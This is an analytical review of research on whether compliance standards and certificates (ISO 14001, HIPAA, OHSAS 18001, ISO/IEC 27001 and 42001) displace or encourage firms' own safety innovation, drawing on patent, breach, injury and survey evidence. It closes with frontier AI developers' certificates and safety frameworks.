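Firms that must obey environmental law often also hold a voluntary certificate. *Research on the Mechanisms and Pathways of Voluntary Environmental Regulation* (2026) examines how the two interact, using 9,891 annual observations of listed Chinese companies in heavily polluting industries from 2008 to 2024. Firms with ISO 14001 certificates applied for more green patents, but the average increase was only about 5%.

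The increase was larger in provinces that imposed heavier environmental fines relative to their industrial output. Among firms the paper classes as unregulated, the estimated effect was almost zero. The paper's explanation is that firms treat the certificate as a token gesture when they face no legal pressure. This would fit Meyer and Rowan's account of decoupling. It also fits Porter and van der Linde's preference for rules that set a required result, because a pollution limit gives a management system's procedures a definite target.

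However, heavier fines in a province may reflect more frequent violations by its firms as well as stricter enforcement. The paper also measures innovation by the number of green patent applications, so it can't show whether legal pressure made the inventions more useful or only more numerous.

The paper also claims that excessive regulation crowds out the benefit of certification by diverting money from research. It did not test this directly, but inferred it from differences between state-owned and private firms and between regions. Private firms responded more strongly to certification, but this doesn't show that stricter rules would have weakened their response. The effect was strongest in the eastern provinces, where the paper describes enforcement as stricter, which suggests the opposite. A direct test would check whether the effect of certification rises with fines up to some level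 and falls beyond it.

According to *Research on the Mechanisms and Pathways of Voluntary Environmental Regulation*, Wang (2025) found that mandatory rules on their own may discourage green innovation to some extent, while voluntary programmes encourage it. Both this and the earlier finding could be right, because a strict law might take money from research in general and still make a certified firm's remaining research more productive than an uncertified firm's.

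For Larkfield, this suggests that a certificate might prompt more new tests in a country that fines companies for discriminatory software than in one that does not. But the Chinese firms chose whether to seek certification, so their experience is a poor guide to what would happen if a law required the certificate itself. Valero-Gil and colleagues have a more relevant, though tentative, finding that the loss of usefulness came more from firms that adopted ISO 14001 for internal reasons, such as efficiency, than from firms in industries where most competitors already had it. Frey and Jegen's account of compulsion implies the opposite. However, Valero-Gil and colleagues inferred each firm's motives from how common certificates were in its industry rather than asking the firms.

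## Breach and injury records: whom compliance makes safer

Records of patient data breaches and workplace injuries measure harm directly, but they are poor evidence of innovation. Most research on breaches covers American hospitals, which must disclose them and whose security tools are listed each year in an industry database. These hospitals were complying with patient data laws rather than a certifiable standard. Researchers studying workplace injuries have examined a management system standard directly.

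### Hospitals with and without mature security operations

In *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, Kwon and Johnson (2013) used data from 243 hospitals to test whether compliance prevents breaches. Because a breach can also change how compliant a hospital is, they estimated both effects together. Compliance significantly improved actual security in hospitals with immature security operations but had no effect in mature hospitals. Breaches reduced compliance only in mature hospitals.

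This fits the theories in which laggards gain most from a common baseline. If compliance had crowded out better in-house methods at mature hospitals, their patients' data should have become less safe. Kwon and Johnson found no such harm, but with only 243 hospitals split into two groups, they could easily have missed a modest one.

Compliance here means how compliant managers believed their own hospital to be, as recorded in surveys by the security company Kroll and HIMSS, a health technology association. In one round, described in *The Impact of Security Practices on Regulatory Compliance and Security Performance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2011), managers at 250 organisations rated their compliance from 1 to 7 by telephone and reported their breaches. Across all the organisations, the ratings had no significant link with breaches. *Security Resources, Capabilities and Cultural Values* (Kwon and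 Johnson, 2012), which used the same survey but a different model, reports that each additional point multiplied the odds of having no breach by about 1.3. The overall link evidently depends on the choice of model.

Hospitals also rated their own compliance very highly. Among the 204 with complete answers, the average rating for HIPAA, the main US law on health privacy, was 6.59 out of 7. If nearly all mature hospitals gave themselves a 7, their ratings would vary too little to predict much, and this alone might explain why compliance seemed to have no effect among them.

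The average comes from another paper, *Security Practices and Regulatory Compliance in the Healthcare Industry*, in which Kwon and Johnson (2012) sorted the 204 hospitals into 97 leaders, 77 followers and 30 laggards based on the security practices they had adopted.

| Practice | Leaders | Laggards |
|---|---|---|
| Technical measures such as firewalls | 99% | 93% |
| A policy for monitoring access to patient records | 94% | 53% |
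| Formal staff education | 97% | 50% |
| Signed agreements with outside contractors | over 99% | 97% |
| Training for contractors | 96% | 20% |

The lagging hospitals had bought the technology and signed the contracts, but many had not trained anyone. A rule that got them to provide training could prevent breaches without anyone devising a new method. The training would still count as safety innovation in the weaker sense, because it would be new to the hospital.

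According to Kroll's *IT Security Planning Should Be a Top 2014 Healthcare Resolution* (2014), Johnson accepted that compliance helps the worst hospitals, but said that those which keep a security plan and regularly update it get far more from their spending. He wanted rules to encourage such plans instead of supplying checklists. ISO/IEC 42001 already requires a firm to plan for its risks and review the plan, so it is closer to Johnson's proposal than to the checklists he criticised. However, a firm could review its plan every year without changing anything of substance.

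### Voluntary and imposed investment

In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, Kwon and Johnson (2014) compared security investments that organisations made before any failure with those they made in response to one. They followed 2,386 healthcare organisations from 2005 to 2009 and used a Cox proportional hazard model.

The hazard is the rate at which organisations that have so far escaped a failure have one at a given moment. The model is

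h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

Here h₀(t) is a baseline hazard that can rise and fall over time, x is a characteristic such as investment, and β is its effect. Each additional unit of x multiplies the hazard by exp(β), the hazard ratio. A ratio of 0.96 means the hazard is 4% lower. The model can also use organisations that never failed during the study, since each counts as having survived until the end of the data.

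Proactive investments were associated with fewer failures, while reactive ones had no clear effect. The benefit of proactive investment was smaller where the organisation faced outside regulatory pressure. In an appendix version of the model, which values security controls in money, each unit of proactive investment was associated with a hazard ratio of 0.960 without a legal requirement and about 0.991 with one. The second ratio is calculated from the sum of the two published coefficients (−0.041 and 0.032).

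Suppose 1% of the hospitals that have not yet had a failure would normally have one in a given month. Ten more units of proactive investment would lower that share to about 0.66% without the law, but only to about 0.91% with it.

This is the most direct measurement of voluntary against imposed safety work in any of these records, and it suggests that safety work loses some usefulness when it is imposed. The likely reason, according to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, is that an organisation under a mandate may aim to meet it instead of analysing its own threats. Motivation crowding would predict the same pattern.

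A less worrying explanation is that the law may make every hospital buy the most useful safeguards first, so whatever a hospital adds later achieves less, even if its staff think as hard as ever. The model also doesn't identify which purchases were involuntary, and a hospital under a legal requirement may have wanted the same firewall anyway. The difference is rather uncertain, since the coefficient of 0.032 is less than twice its standard error of 0.017.

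The law itself was also associated with much greater safety, with a hazard ratio of 0.212 in the same model, so an organisation with no security investment had about a fifth of the hazard if the law applied. Valero-Gil and colleagues similarly found that environmental certificates went with better overall performance but less benefit from each invention. A regulator might accept that trade-off, particularly if most organisations invest little on their own. It is less attractive for organisations that would have invested heavily, because the law's advantage shrinks as proactive investment grows.

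### A scheme whose effects changed within two years

The US government paid hospitals to adopt electronic health records if they attested to "meaningful use" of the records. *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) matched attesting hospitals with similar ones that had not attested and compared how their breaches changed.

| Type of breach | Short term | Later |
|---|---|---|
| External | Fewer | No continued improvement |
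| Accidental, by insiders | More | Fewer |
| Malicious, by insiders | No link | No link |

The external result is what one would expect from a pass mark, with hospitals closing some gaps to qualify and then improving no further. The same result could occur if attackers adapted to the new defences.

Accidents may have risen because staff made mistakes with unfamiliar software, or because the new systems revealed mistakes that nobody used to notice. In either case the later fall is encouraging, since hospitals had little reason to become worse at noticing accidents once the systems were in place. Researchers who looked only at the first year would have concluded that the scheme protected hospitals from outsiders but made their own staff more careless. An early study of ISO/IEC 42001 could go wrong in the same way.

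### How researchers inferred symbolic adoption

The laggards with contracts but no training look like cases of decoupling. In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) looked for such organisations in data they assembled on over 5,000 hospitals and 938 breaches from 2005 to 2013. No register lists hospitals that adopt technology for show, so the researchers inferred which ones did.

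The analysis first fits a growth mixture model to the breach records. In this model, each hospital belongs to one of two hidden groups, each with its own initial likelihood of a breach and its own trend. Fitting the model estimates the trends and the probability that each hospital belongs to each group. The likelihood of a breach stayed fairly flat after 2006 in one group and climbed steeply in the other.

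They then found that the climbing group tended to include older, smaller, for-profit and religious hospitals, hospitals in smaller chains, and those slower to take up new technology. Theories based on Meyer and Rowan's had led the researchers to expect symbolic adoption in such hospitals, so they labelled the climbing group symbolic and the flat group substantive. They had expected teaching hospitals to adopt symbolically too, but these tended to be in the flat group.

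Nobody observed how any hospital used its technology. The label "symbolic" therefore partly describes a worsening breach record, so symbolic adopters unsurprisingly had more breaches. A small, old hospital with a tight budget could show the same pattern while taking security seriously.

If the model fits, the symbolic group also can't have included more than about one hospital in twenty. The model estimated that by 2013 hospitals in this group were about 38 percentage points more likely to have a breach than those in the other group, yet only 121 of 5,882 hospitals (2%) had one that year. Surely more than one hospital in twenty has paperwork that nobody follows, so many hospitals in the "substantive" group probably had some too.

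Angst and colleagues concluded that symbolic adoption makes security investment less effective. They measured investment by counting up to ten security technologies. With t as the number of years since 2005, their coefficients imply that each additional technology changed the log odds of a breach by

−0.12 + 0.06t in the symbolic group

0.38 + 0.02t in the substantive group

By 2013 (t = 8), the results are 0.36 and 0.54. Both are positive, so hospitals with more security technology had more breaches in both groups. The conclusion about symbolic adopters is based on the trend, which worsened faster in their group. With standard errors of about 0.03 and 0.01, the difference between 0.06 and 0.02 could be due to chance.

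Firewalls themselves are unlikely to cause breaches. The researchers suggest that publicity about new security systems may attract hackers, or that hospitals with more to steal buy more protection. Their list of technologies also includes intrusion detection systems, which are designed to reveal break-ins.

Evidence from outside healthcare also supports at least the point that buying tools is not enough. *Where is IT in Information Security?*, which covers 260 listed US firms over eight years, reports that security investment may not prevent breaches unless heightened security awareness accompanies it.

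### Safer sites, or sites that became safer

OHSAS 18001 was a management system standard for workplace health and safety, and the basis of today's ISO 45001. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) linked certification records from 1995 to 2016 with US government data on injuries at individual workplaces.

Sites with fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones were more likely to seek the certificate. To separate this selection effect from the improvement due to certification, the study matched each certified site with a similar uncertified one and compared their trends. Certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%.

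An invented example shows how the two effects combine.

| Average injuries a year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that never certify | 10 | 9 |
| Sites that certify | 8 | 5.8 |

Without a certificate, the second group's figure would have fallen by a tenth, from 8 to 7.2, in line with the general decline. Its actual figure is about 20% lower than 7.2. A customer who compares only the later figures will see 36% fewer injuries at certified sites and may credit the standard with the whole difference.

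A Danish study found that workplaces adopting certified safety systems were already safer than others, but it found no improvement from certification. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 workplaces that adopted these systems with 12,297 that did not. The adopters' rate of severe accidents was already 14% lower two years before certification, and it was 15% lower three years after. If the rate had fallen a further 20%, as in the American data, it would have been about 31% lower, which is outside the study's 95% confidence interval of 3% to 25%.

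The two studies counted different things. The American one included all recorded cases, and a safety system may prevent many cut fingers without preventing many falls from scaffolding. However, the Danish researchers found no decline in total reportable accidents either. They also point out that workplaces may have improved while preparing for their first audit. If that preparation began more than two years before the audit, some of the apparent selection was an effect of the standard.

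Neither study shows how certified workplaces improved. If the American estimate of 20% is right, workers may have become safer because the sites invented better ways of finding hazards, or only because the sites made people wear the gloves they already had. The estimate would also mean that, on average, certification improved safety at these sites at least as much as losing whatever it displaced reduced it.

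### Breaches that never enter the record

Angst and colleagues cite an estimate that only one breach in ten is discovered. Disclosure rules then leave some discovered breaches off the government's public list, which covers only those that affect at least 500 people, according to Vanderbilt University's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*

Suppose a hospital has 20 breaches a year and detects two. It then develops a better way to search its access logs, which halves the number of breaches to 10 and lets it detect five. Its patients are safer, but its recorded breaches have risen from two to five.

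Something like this probably happens in practice. In their 2012 presentation, Kwon and Johnson found that moving from none of five audit practices to all of them cut the odds of reporting no breach by 93%. A hospital that had a 90% chance of reporting no breach would then have about a 39% chance. They took this to mean that audits help organisations detect and report breaches, not that audits cause them.

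Differences in detection could also distort the contrast between mature and immature hospitals. If compliance leads a mature hospital to prevent more breaches and also to discover more of those that remain, the number it records may not change. An immature hospital that complies by installing basic safeguards, without looking harder for intrusions, would show the full benefit in its records. The true effects in the two groups might then be more alike than they appear.

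Breach counts depend partly on how a study assigns breaches to hospitals. Angst and colleagues treated a breach at a hospital chain as a breach at every member hospital, because most hospitals share an electronic patient index with their chain. For 2005 to 2010, this gave them 515 affected hospitals, while Kwon and Johnson's 2014 study found 234 in the same databases.

Breach and injury records are less informative about rare disasters. Suppose 50 firms each have a one in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe every year. Over ten years, there is a 61% chance that none of them has one. If a standard halves the risk, that chance rises only to 78%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence both that the standard works and that it has displaced nothing important. The records are informative about frequent harms, but preventing a catastrophe may require quite different methods.

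### Technically advanced and organisationally young

AI developers don't clearly belong to either of Kwon and Johnson's groups. Many employ outstanding engineers but are young organisations that have grown quickly. If technical skill made a firm mature, the hospital results would suggest that compliance does little for them.

The comparison of leaders and laggards suggests otherwise. Nearly all the hospitals had the technology, but the laggards fell behind on training, monitoring and the supervision of contractors. An AI developer could likewise have excellent tests for dangerous behaviour and no reliable way to ensure that someone reads the results before a release. Its safety work would be more mature in some parts than in others, and a standard might improve how it reviews results without improving the tests.

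This assumes that the standard requires practices that work. An immature hospital could copy staff training and access monitoring from hospitals that had used them for years. Some AI hazards have no established method to copy, and a developer that meets the standard may only gain an orderly way of running tests of unknown value. So the gains among immature hospitals probably carry over best to ordinary failures, such as skipped checks and unreported incidents. Larkfield would benefit if it kept forgetting to run its paired-application test, but not if the test itself were poor.

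The hospitals were also subject to legislation and could be fined. A developer that seeks a certificate voluntarily may resemble the Danish workplaces, which were already safer than their competitors two years before they were certified. If so, the organisations most likely to gain from a common baseline would be the least likely to adopt it voluntarily. A law or a large customer could require them to adopt it, but Kwon and Johnson's 2014 results suggest that the same pressure might make more diligent firms' safety work somewhat less effective.

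## Surveys, interviews and case studies: what firms add to the standards they follow

Breach registers record failures but not what an organisation did to prevent them. The organisation's staff can say which safeguards it added, what prompted each one and whether anybody uses it. Complementary measures are safeguards a firm adds beyond what its compliance standard requires. They should be rare if firms stop looking for risks once they comply.

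In *Above and Beyond*, Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues (2022) asked 40 American security professionals about the standards their organisations followed. Thirty-seven said their organisations did more than the standards required. Only ten thought compliance protected their organisation from most threats, while 23 thought it did not and seven were unsure. Respondents had 15 years of experience on average, and most worked in government, information technology or education.

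These figures count against the idea that compliance usually stops other security work, but they are less informative about whether it slows that work. The respondents reported 300 complementary measures, or about eight for each organisation that had any. An organisation with eight might have had twelve if it had spent less on audits, and every organisation in the survey followed a standard, so there was no comparison group.

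The 37 also can't be used to estimate how common added measures are among American organisations in general. Stevens and colleagues recruited through personal contacts, mailing lists and social media, and told people what the study was about. If only 60% of organisations added measures, but their staff were eight times as likely to answer as staff elsewhere, about 92% of the answers would come from organisations that had added something, almost exactly what the survey found.

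Of the ten respondents who trusted compliance, seven still described additional measures against specific threats. If the other three added nothing, they were the only ones in the survey, since 37 of the 40 respondents went further. The probability of all three being among those ten by chance is only about 1 in 80. Crowding out may therefore depend on whether people believe the standard is enough. But that belief could also be an excuse from staff whose organisation had no money for anything else.

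### Known tools and new methods

Most of the additions were products or practices that other organisations already used.

| Complementary measure | What it does | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | Asks for more than a password at login | 32 |
| Endpoint detection and response | Looks for suspicious activity on workstations | 26 |
| Access reviews | Check periodically who can use which accounts | 21 |
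| Threat hunting | Searches for intruders who have got past the defences | 20 |
| Threat modelling | Works out likely attacks and plans against them | 16 |

Multi-factor authentication is an innovation only in the weaker sense that it is new to the firm. Threat hunting and threat modelling are closer to exploration, because they involve looking for risks that nobody has listed yet. At Larkfield, buying a tool that compares shortlisting rates would resemble adopting multi-factor authentication. Asking an engineer to spend every Friday trying to make the software treat applicants unfairly would resemble threat hunting or threat modelling.

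The questionnaire was unlikely to reveal much that was new to the field, because it offered 18 measures taken from the security literature and respondents' own entries added only about five more. Respondents could easily have left out a test devised in-house that had no common name. Some of the measures may not have gone beyond the standards. Stevens and colleagues checked many of them against the standards but could not tell, for instance, whether NIST's Cybersecurity Framework required multi-factor authentication, because the framework specifies only authentication "commensurate with the risk".

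Respondents were most satisfied with measures that needed little attention. The odds of a higher satisfaction rating for threat hunting and other defences that staff must keep adapting were about a ninth of the odds for passive defences such as multi-factor authentication. Managers who fund the measures their staff like would therefore tend to neglect exploration even without audits.

### What prompted the additions

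Security incidents were the most common reason for adding a measure. Twenty-one respondents mentioned them, although the survey had not asked about breaches. One recalled that, after a public data breach, the team was under immediate pressure to show senior managers it was doing something. Three said that new measures, whether or not they related to the incident, signalled that the organisation was putting money and people into security.

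Budgets were a key factor for 20 respondents, and 16 relied heavily on outside experts or marketing. Eight managers said they had adopted a total of 26 measures that their technical staff suggested. Five respondents complained about executives who chose products without consulting technicians. One called the result a "dumpster fire" because the product worked on only a fraction of the company's systems.

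Incidents complicate the idea that standards crowd out innovation. A breach exposes a gap and makes security funding easier to get. One respondent remarked that a team with perfect security would lose its funding to somebody who needed it more. So a standard that prevented ordinary incidents could also reduce the innovation they prompt. A researcher counting new methods would see a decline, even though the standard had kept people's data safe.

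This is less reassuring for rare and severe hazards. If Larkfield funds its career-break test only after a newspaper reports that the software rejects mothers returning to work, the test comes late but still helps the next applicants. When a failure could be catastrophic, a firm has to work out which test it needs before the first incident.

### Additions that did not work

Eleven respondents described complementary measures that brought little or no benefit because they were poorly managed. One organisation had paid a six-figure sum for intrusion detection systems and left them in storage. Another invited outsiders to report weaknesses, then let the reports pile up. Thirteen said it was hard to keep their complementary measures up to date, a complaint that security staff also make about standards.

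Missing documentation caused some of these failures. One organisation hired threat hunters although it had no current map of its network, and its compliance programmes did not require one. The hunters had to search a system that its own administrators did not understand. This slightly supports Zollo and Winter's view that documentation can help people explore. Procedures could also hinder work, including those that organisations had imposed on themselves. One change-approval board missed its own deadlines and delayed a new security platform.

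One respondent reported that additional measures (threat hunting, live exercises and a programme for outside reports) had found "numerous gaps that scoped tests required annually did not find".

Stevens and colleagues recommend that standards require organisations to document, monitor and staff any complementary measures they adopt, without prescribing which ones. Such a requirement might have got the intrusion detection systems out of storage. But it would also give auditors something to check for every new idea, which could discourage a small team from trying one. A firm could reduce this risk by exempting experiments for a few months and documenting only those it keeps.

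### Flaws that survive perfect compliance

In-house methods matter more if the standard has gaps. For *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues read three American security standards line by line, looking for what could go wrong if an organisation did exactly what the text required and nothing else. They found 148 problems and asked four practitioners to assess 49 of them.

| What the standard protects | Requirements | Problems found | Assessed | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
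|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal tax data | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Payment card data | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Electric grid systems | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

Practitioners confirmed a problem if they had seen it before or could find its consequences in their own systems. They called it plausible if they had not seen it but thought it could occur elsewhere. The researchers prioritized the most serious problems for assessment, so the 73% confirmation rate may not hold for the 99 problems that nobody assessed. The low figure for the grid comes from a single expert, who had helped write that family of standards and noted that its other documents covered some of the gaps.

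A few of the flaws forced organisations to do something worse than they might have chosen themselves. The tax standard required staff to change their passwords at fixed intervals, which encourages people to write them down. An organisation with a better password policy would have had to abandon it, which is a clear case of crowding out. ISO/IEC 42001 prescribes few methods in such detail, so it should cause less crowding out.

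It is more likely to share the most common weakness, which is text that is ambiguous or leaves out something an organisation needs to know, such as how soon it must repair the faults that a test reveals. This weakness accounted for 100 of the 148 problems. Vague wording lets a firm use its own methods, but it also lets the firm do very little.

Organisations often added their own protections where a standard fell short. The payment card standard, for example, relied on antivirus software alone to keep out malware. A healthcare manager in the 2022 survey by Stevens and colleagues said their organisation added endpoint detection after antivirus failed to prevent a breach. The payment card expert rated the antivirus problem as only plausible, partly because other defences had made organisations less dependent on antivirus.

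The two experts on the tax standard worked for New York City's cyber command. They confirmed most of the problems but described in-house defences that made many of them less dangerous. A board reviewed every requested change to the system, and an automatic inventory raised an alert whenever a new device joined the network. The tax standard did not require defences this strong, and if preparing for audits had displaced them, its flaws would have put taxpayers' data at greater risk. The harm from crowding out thus depends partly on how much a standard misses, and an AI standard written while test methods are still immature may miss a lot.

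Product certification can leave similar gaps. Mandal, Ami and colleagues, in *"Belt and suspenders" or "just red tape"?*, examined 11 certified apps that control smart devices. They found 35 serious weaknesses in nine of them, compared with 22 in eight of 11 similar uncertified apps. The samples are too small to show that certified apps are worse. The researchers also could not establish that the weaknesses broke the standard, because it contained phrases such as "where possible".

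In one popular app, the code built the name of a weak encryption setting from pieces of a stronger setting's name, apparently to get past security checks. The programmer had found a new way to make weak encryption look compliant. Most of the 173 users whom Mandal and colleagues surveyed trusted certified apps to be secure. If Larkfield's customers had the same trust, they would ask few questions about its tests.

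### When looking for faults is expensive

The audit of the three standards also found rules that penalize firms for doing additional work. The payment card standard told auditors to make certain checks only if a firm had installed wireless scanning or automated monitoring, so a firm without these safeguards could not fail the checks. Stevens and colleagues considered the effect on security small in this case, but the rule gives firms a reason not to install the safeguards.

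The disincentive to take extra precautions is stronger on the electric grid, where fines can reach $1 million a day and can apply even to faults that companies report themselves. The grid expert argued that companies that take such precautions find more faults and so risk more fines. Many companies were also unwilling to store their event logs on a separate machine, partly because they could be fined over that machine too. The expert wanted the regulator to stop fining companies for faults they report and to give credit to those that help protect the sector.

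This is one expert's opinion, but it describes a direct way for a standard to suppress the search for unknown risks. ISO/IEC 42001 carries no fines of its own, but a weaker version of the incentive remains because auditors hold a firm to its own written procedures. The incentive would grow if a law attached penalties to the standard.

Preparing for audits also takes a lot of time, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument requires. New York's compliance team and several technicians spent about four months getting ready for one inspection of their tax data systems. According to the grid expert, power companies often spend a year preparing for an audit that comes every three years. But nobody recorded what New York's technicians would otherwise have done with that time, and some of the preparation consisted of repairs that should have happened earlier.

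Stevens and colleagues then tried to report the flaws but found no clear way to do so. They contacted the US tax authority nine times in three months and received only automated replies. Two organisations that register software weaknesses said compliance documents were outside their remit. The payment card council was more responsive, and the next version of its standard extended protection from the part of a network that holds card data to the whole network, as the researchers had recommended.

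A firm that invents a better test than the standard requires would face the same obstacle. It could use the test to protect its own customers, but its competitors would learn of it only if the firm published it or somebody got it added to the standard's next edition, which the grid expert expected to take years. Where standards bodies do adopt firms' suggestions, one firm's complementary measure can become the minimum for every firm that follows the standard, and the benefit to the public could exceed that of the safety work the standard displaced.

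### What certified firms report

Respondents to the American surveys mostly worked under mandatory rules. *Information security management in ICT and non-ICT sector companies* (Mirtsch, Blind and colleagues, 2021) surveyed German firms certified to ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. Of the 806 firms contacted, 125 gave usable answers. Firms rated each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

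| Type | Item | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Preventing incidents | 4.09 |
| Motive | Demand from customers | 3.94 |
| Motive | Response to a specific incident | 1.34 |
| Effect | Greater staff awareness | 4.35 |
| Effect | Better information security | 4.24 |
| Effect | Lower internal costs from incidents | 2.56 |
| Obstacle | Time needed | 4.16 |
| Obstacle | Need for outside consultants | 3.80 |
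| Obstacle | Lack of commitment from top management | 1.70 |

Hardly any of these firms sought the certificate because of an incident, whereas incidents were the leading reason for complementary measures in the American survey. The two kinds of security work may compete less than one would expect, because customers' demands prompt certification while breaches prompt the search for better measures. They could still compete for the same people once both are under way.

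The firms' ratings of the effects are opinions, and firms that found the certificate useless may have given it up before the survey. Awareness and security could also improve with either more or fewer new methods. Mirtsch and colleagues mention earlier research in which firms with innovative products were more likely to hold the certificate, so a simple comparison of firms with and without it would overstate the standard's benefit to innovation.

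The high rating for consultants is worrying because several studies have found that consultants could hamper a firm's own learning, according to a review of 96 publications, *The ISO/IEC 27001 information security management standard* (Culot, Nassimbeni and colleagues, 2021). Zollo and Winter would predict this, but a firm with no security expert might learn even less without a consultant. Only about a quarter of the reviewed studies discussed the effects of certification, and only half of those offered evidence.

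Terziovski and Guerrero (2014), in *ISO 9000 quality system certification and its impact on product and process innovation performance*, found no significant link between certification and product innovation among 220 Australian organisations. They measured product innovation by such things as how quickly new products reached the market. Certified organisations did more process innovation. They were more likely to restructure and to have departments treat one another as customers.

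An internal risk method is a process rather than a product, so this seems encouraging for safety work. However, reorganising work does not add a new test. At Larkfield, engineers who find a fault might now hand it to a named colleague who must fix it. That could protect more applicants than another test would, but leave the firm no better at noticing bias against career breaks. Terziovski and Guerrero suspect that certification drives out the variation that new products depend on, and they advise managers to be careful about which processes they certify.

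### Certified factories from the inside

Surveys usually depend on one person per firm, often a manager. For *Corporate Greening through ISO 14001* (Boiral, 2007), researchers visited nine Canadian industrial sites certified to this environmental standard, including paper mills, a mine and an aluminium smelter. They interviewed 21 environmental specialists, 31 managers and 30 other employees, most of them production operators. About a third of the 82 had played no part in introducing the standard.

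Employees generally had only a vague idea of what the system required, and daily practice usually remained somewhat detached from it. Almost every site sought the certificate mainly because head office had asked for it. Boiral concludes that the sites tended to adopt the standard ceremonially, to show outsiders that they conformed. Yet sites that followed it rigorously often made real improvements, mostly technical and administrative.

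This mixture doesn't fit either decoupling or displacement alone. An operator who barely knows the system exists is unlikely to have given up a promising idea because of it, but the specialists who maintain the documents might well have, and a small environmental department may come up with most of a factory's new ideas about pollution. Similarly, Larkfield's certificate could take up half the time of the few people who design its tests while leaving 110 of its 120 employees unaffected.

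Boiral, like the interviewers in the green patent study, steered the discussion. He chose questions to bring out contradictions between what managers said and what the sites did, so he was likely to find some. A sample of nine sites also can't show how common ceremonial adoption is.

Aravind and Christmann (2011) tested whether implementation matters across a larger group of facilities. According to Ferron Vilchez (2016), facilities that had spent little time or money on maintaining their ISO 14001 systems performed no better environmentally than uncertified ones, while those that implemented the standard well did perform better. On average, certified facilities did not differ significantly from the others, so a study that recorded only certification would have missed the effect of good implementation.

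Well-run facilities may implement any standard carefully and also pollute less, so the standard need not have caused the difference. The result still counts against a strong version of crowding out. If maintaining the system mainly took time from more useful work, the facilities that put the most effort into it should have done worse. Those facilities could still have developed fewer new methods, which Aravind and Christmann did not measure; they measured environmental performance.

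Outside pressure might push firms towards either substantive or symbolic adoption. *Substantive versus Symbolic Implementation of ISO 14001*, a study of Greek firms, argues that pressure affects how fully firms build the standard into their work, though perhaps not linearly. Some pressure might lead managers to take the system seriously, while more might lead them to focus on the audit. If so, a modest requirement from customers could do more for safety work than a strict legal one.

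### What staff notice and what they cannot know

An inventory of security technologies, like the one behind the hospital research, would include an intrusion detection system that an organisation had left in storage, and a statement of applicability might too. Only somebody who works there is likely to know that nobody installed the system, or that an executive bought it without asking the engineers. Staff also know which ideas they dropped before anyone wrote them down, and crowding out would consist of losing such ideas.

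Surveys, interviews and case studies are less reliable about what would have happened without the standard. The New York experts had to judge each flaw as if the organisation followed the text and did nothing else. One said this was hard because he knew about the city's other security projects. Similarly, an engineer might blame an audit for an abandoned test and forget that the budget ran out the same month.

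Such answers would be more useful if interviewers asked about specific events and their dates. An interviewer could ask Larkfield's engineers to list every test they proposed in the past two years, when it was turned down and by whom, and what they worked on instead, rather than asking whether certification hinders them. The engineers' complaint would be much more convincing if the rejections clustered in the months before an audit and the engineers often prepared for the audit instead. Interviewers would need to speak to engineers as well as their managers, since a manager may never have heard of a test an engineer decided not to propose.

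## What frontier AI developers have done with certificates and with their own safety frameworks

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, publish more about their safety methods than most certified firms do. They date and number the versions of their policies, and their researchers describe new safeguards in papers. Outsiders can therefore often check whether a method came before or after a certificate, which is rarely possible with the surveys of factories and security teams. But there are only a handful of these companies, and most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

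### Certificates and their dates

Google Cloud announced its ISO/IEC certificate on 18 December 2024 (Manfra, 2024). Its compliance page now lists Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app as certified, but does not mention Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models. Anthropic announced a certificate for its AI management system on 13 January 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). Microsoft reports that it had one for Microsoft 365 Copilot by March 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). It also reports one for Security Copilot and for the models it offers through its Azure cloud service.

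OpenAI's certificate is harder to date. Its *Security & privacy* page states that the company maintains an ISO/IEC 42001 management system covering its consumer and business products and models, and shows a badge for the certificate, but gives no starting date. Neither *Product compliance status* (2026), OpenAI's table of which audits cover which products, nor the certificate announcements on its *Trust Portal* mention the standard.

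All three leading developers also have a frontier safety framework, a company's own published rules for testing its models for severe risks and acting on the results. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

| Company | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | What it covers | First version of its own framework |
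|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January 2025 | The company's AI management system | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | Date not stated | Consumer and business products and models | December 2023 |
| Google | December 2024 | Cloud Platform, Workspace and the Gemini app | May 2024 (Google DeepMind) |

Anthropic published its policy three months before ISO/IEC 42001 came out, and Google DeepMind published its framework seven months before Google Cloud received its certificate. Certification therefore can't explain why these frameworks exist, and if it displaced anything at these two companies, it did so from 2025 onwards. Such an effect would be difficult to detect because their staff, revenue and models were all growing quickly in those years, and there is no similar developer without a certificate to serve as a control group.

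The scope of a certificate may matter as much as its date. If Google's auditors deal mainly with the people who run its cloud products, the audit may hardly affect the researchers who design tests for dangerous capabilities. That would protect the researchers' time, as a separate exploratory unit would, but customers would learn little about those tests from the certificate.

Registry listing dates can mislead statistical studies of these effects. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives a listing date of 21 October 2025, nine months after the company announced its certificate. A study that used the listing date would count most of Anthropic's first certified year as uncertified, including the month in which the company introduced its most important new safeguard.

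### From a threshold to a new safeguard

That safeguard is the best-documented case of an internal framework leading to a new method. Anthropic's policy required stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), if a model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. ASL-3 had two parts, one addressing misuse by users and the other addressing theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

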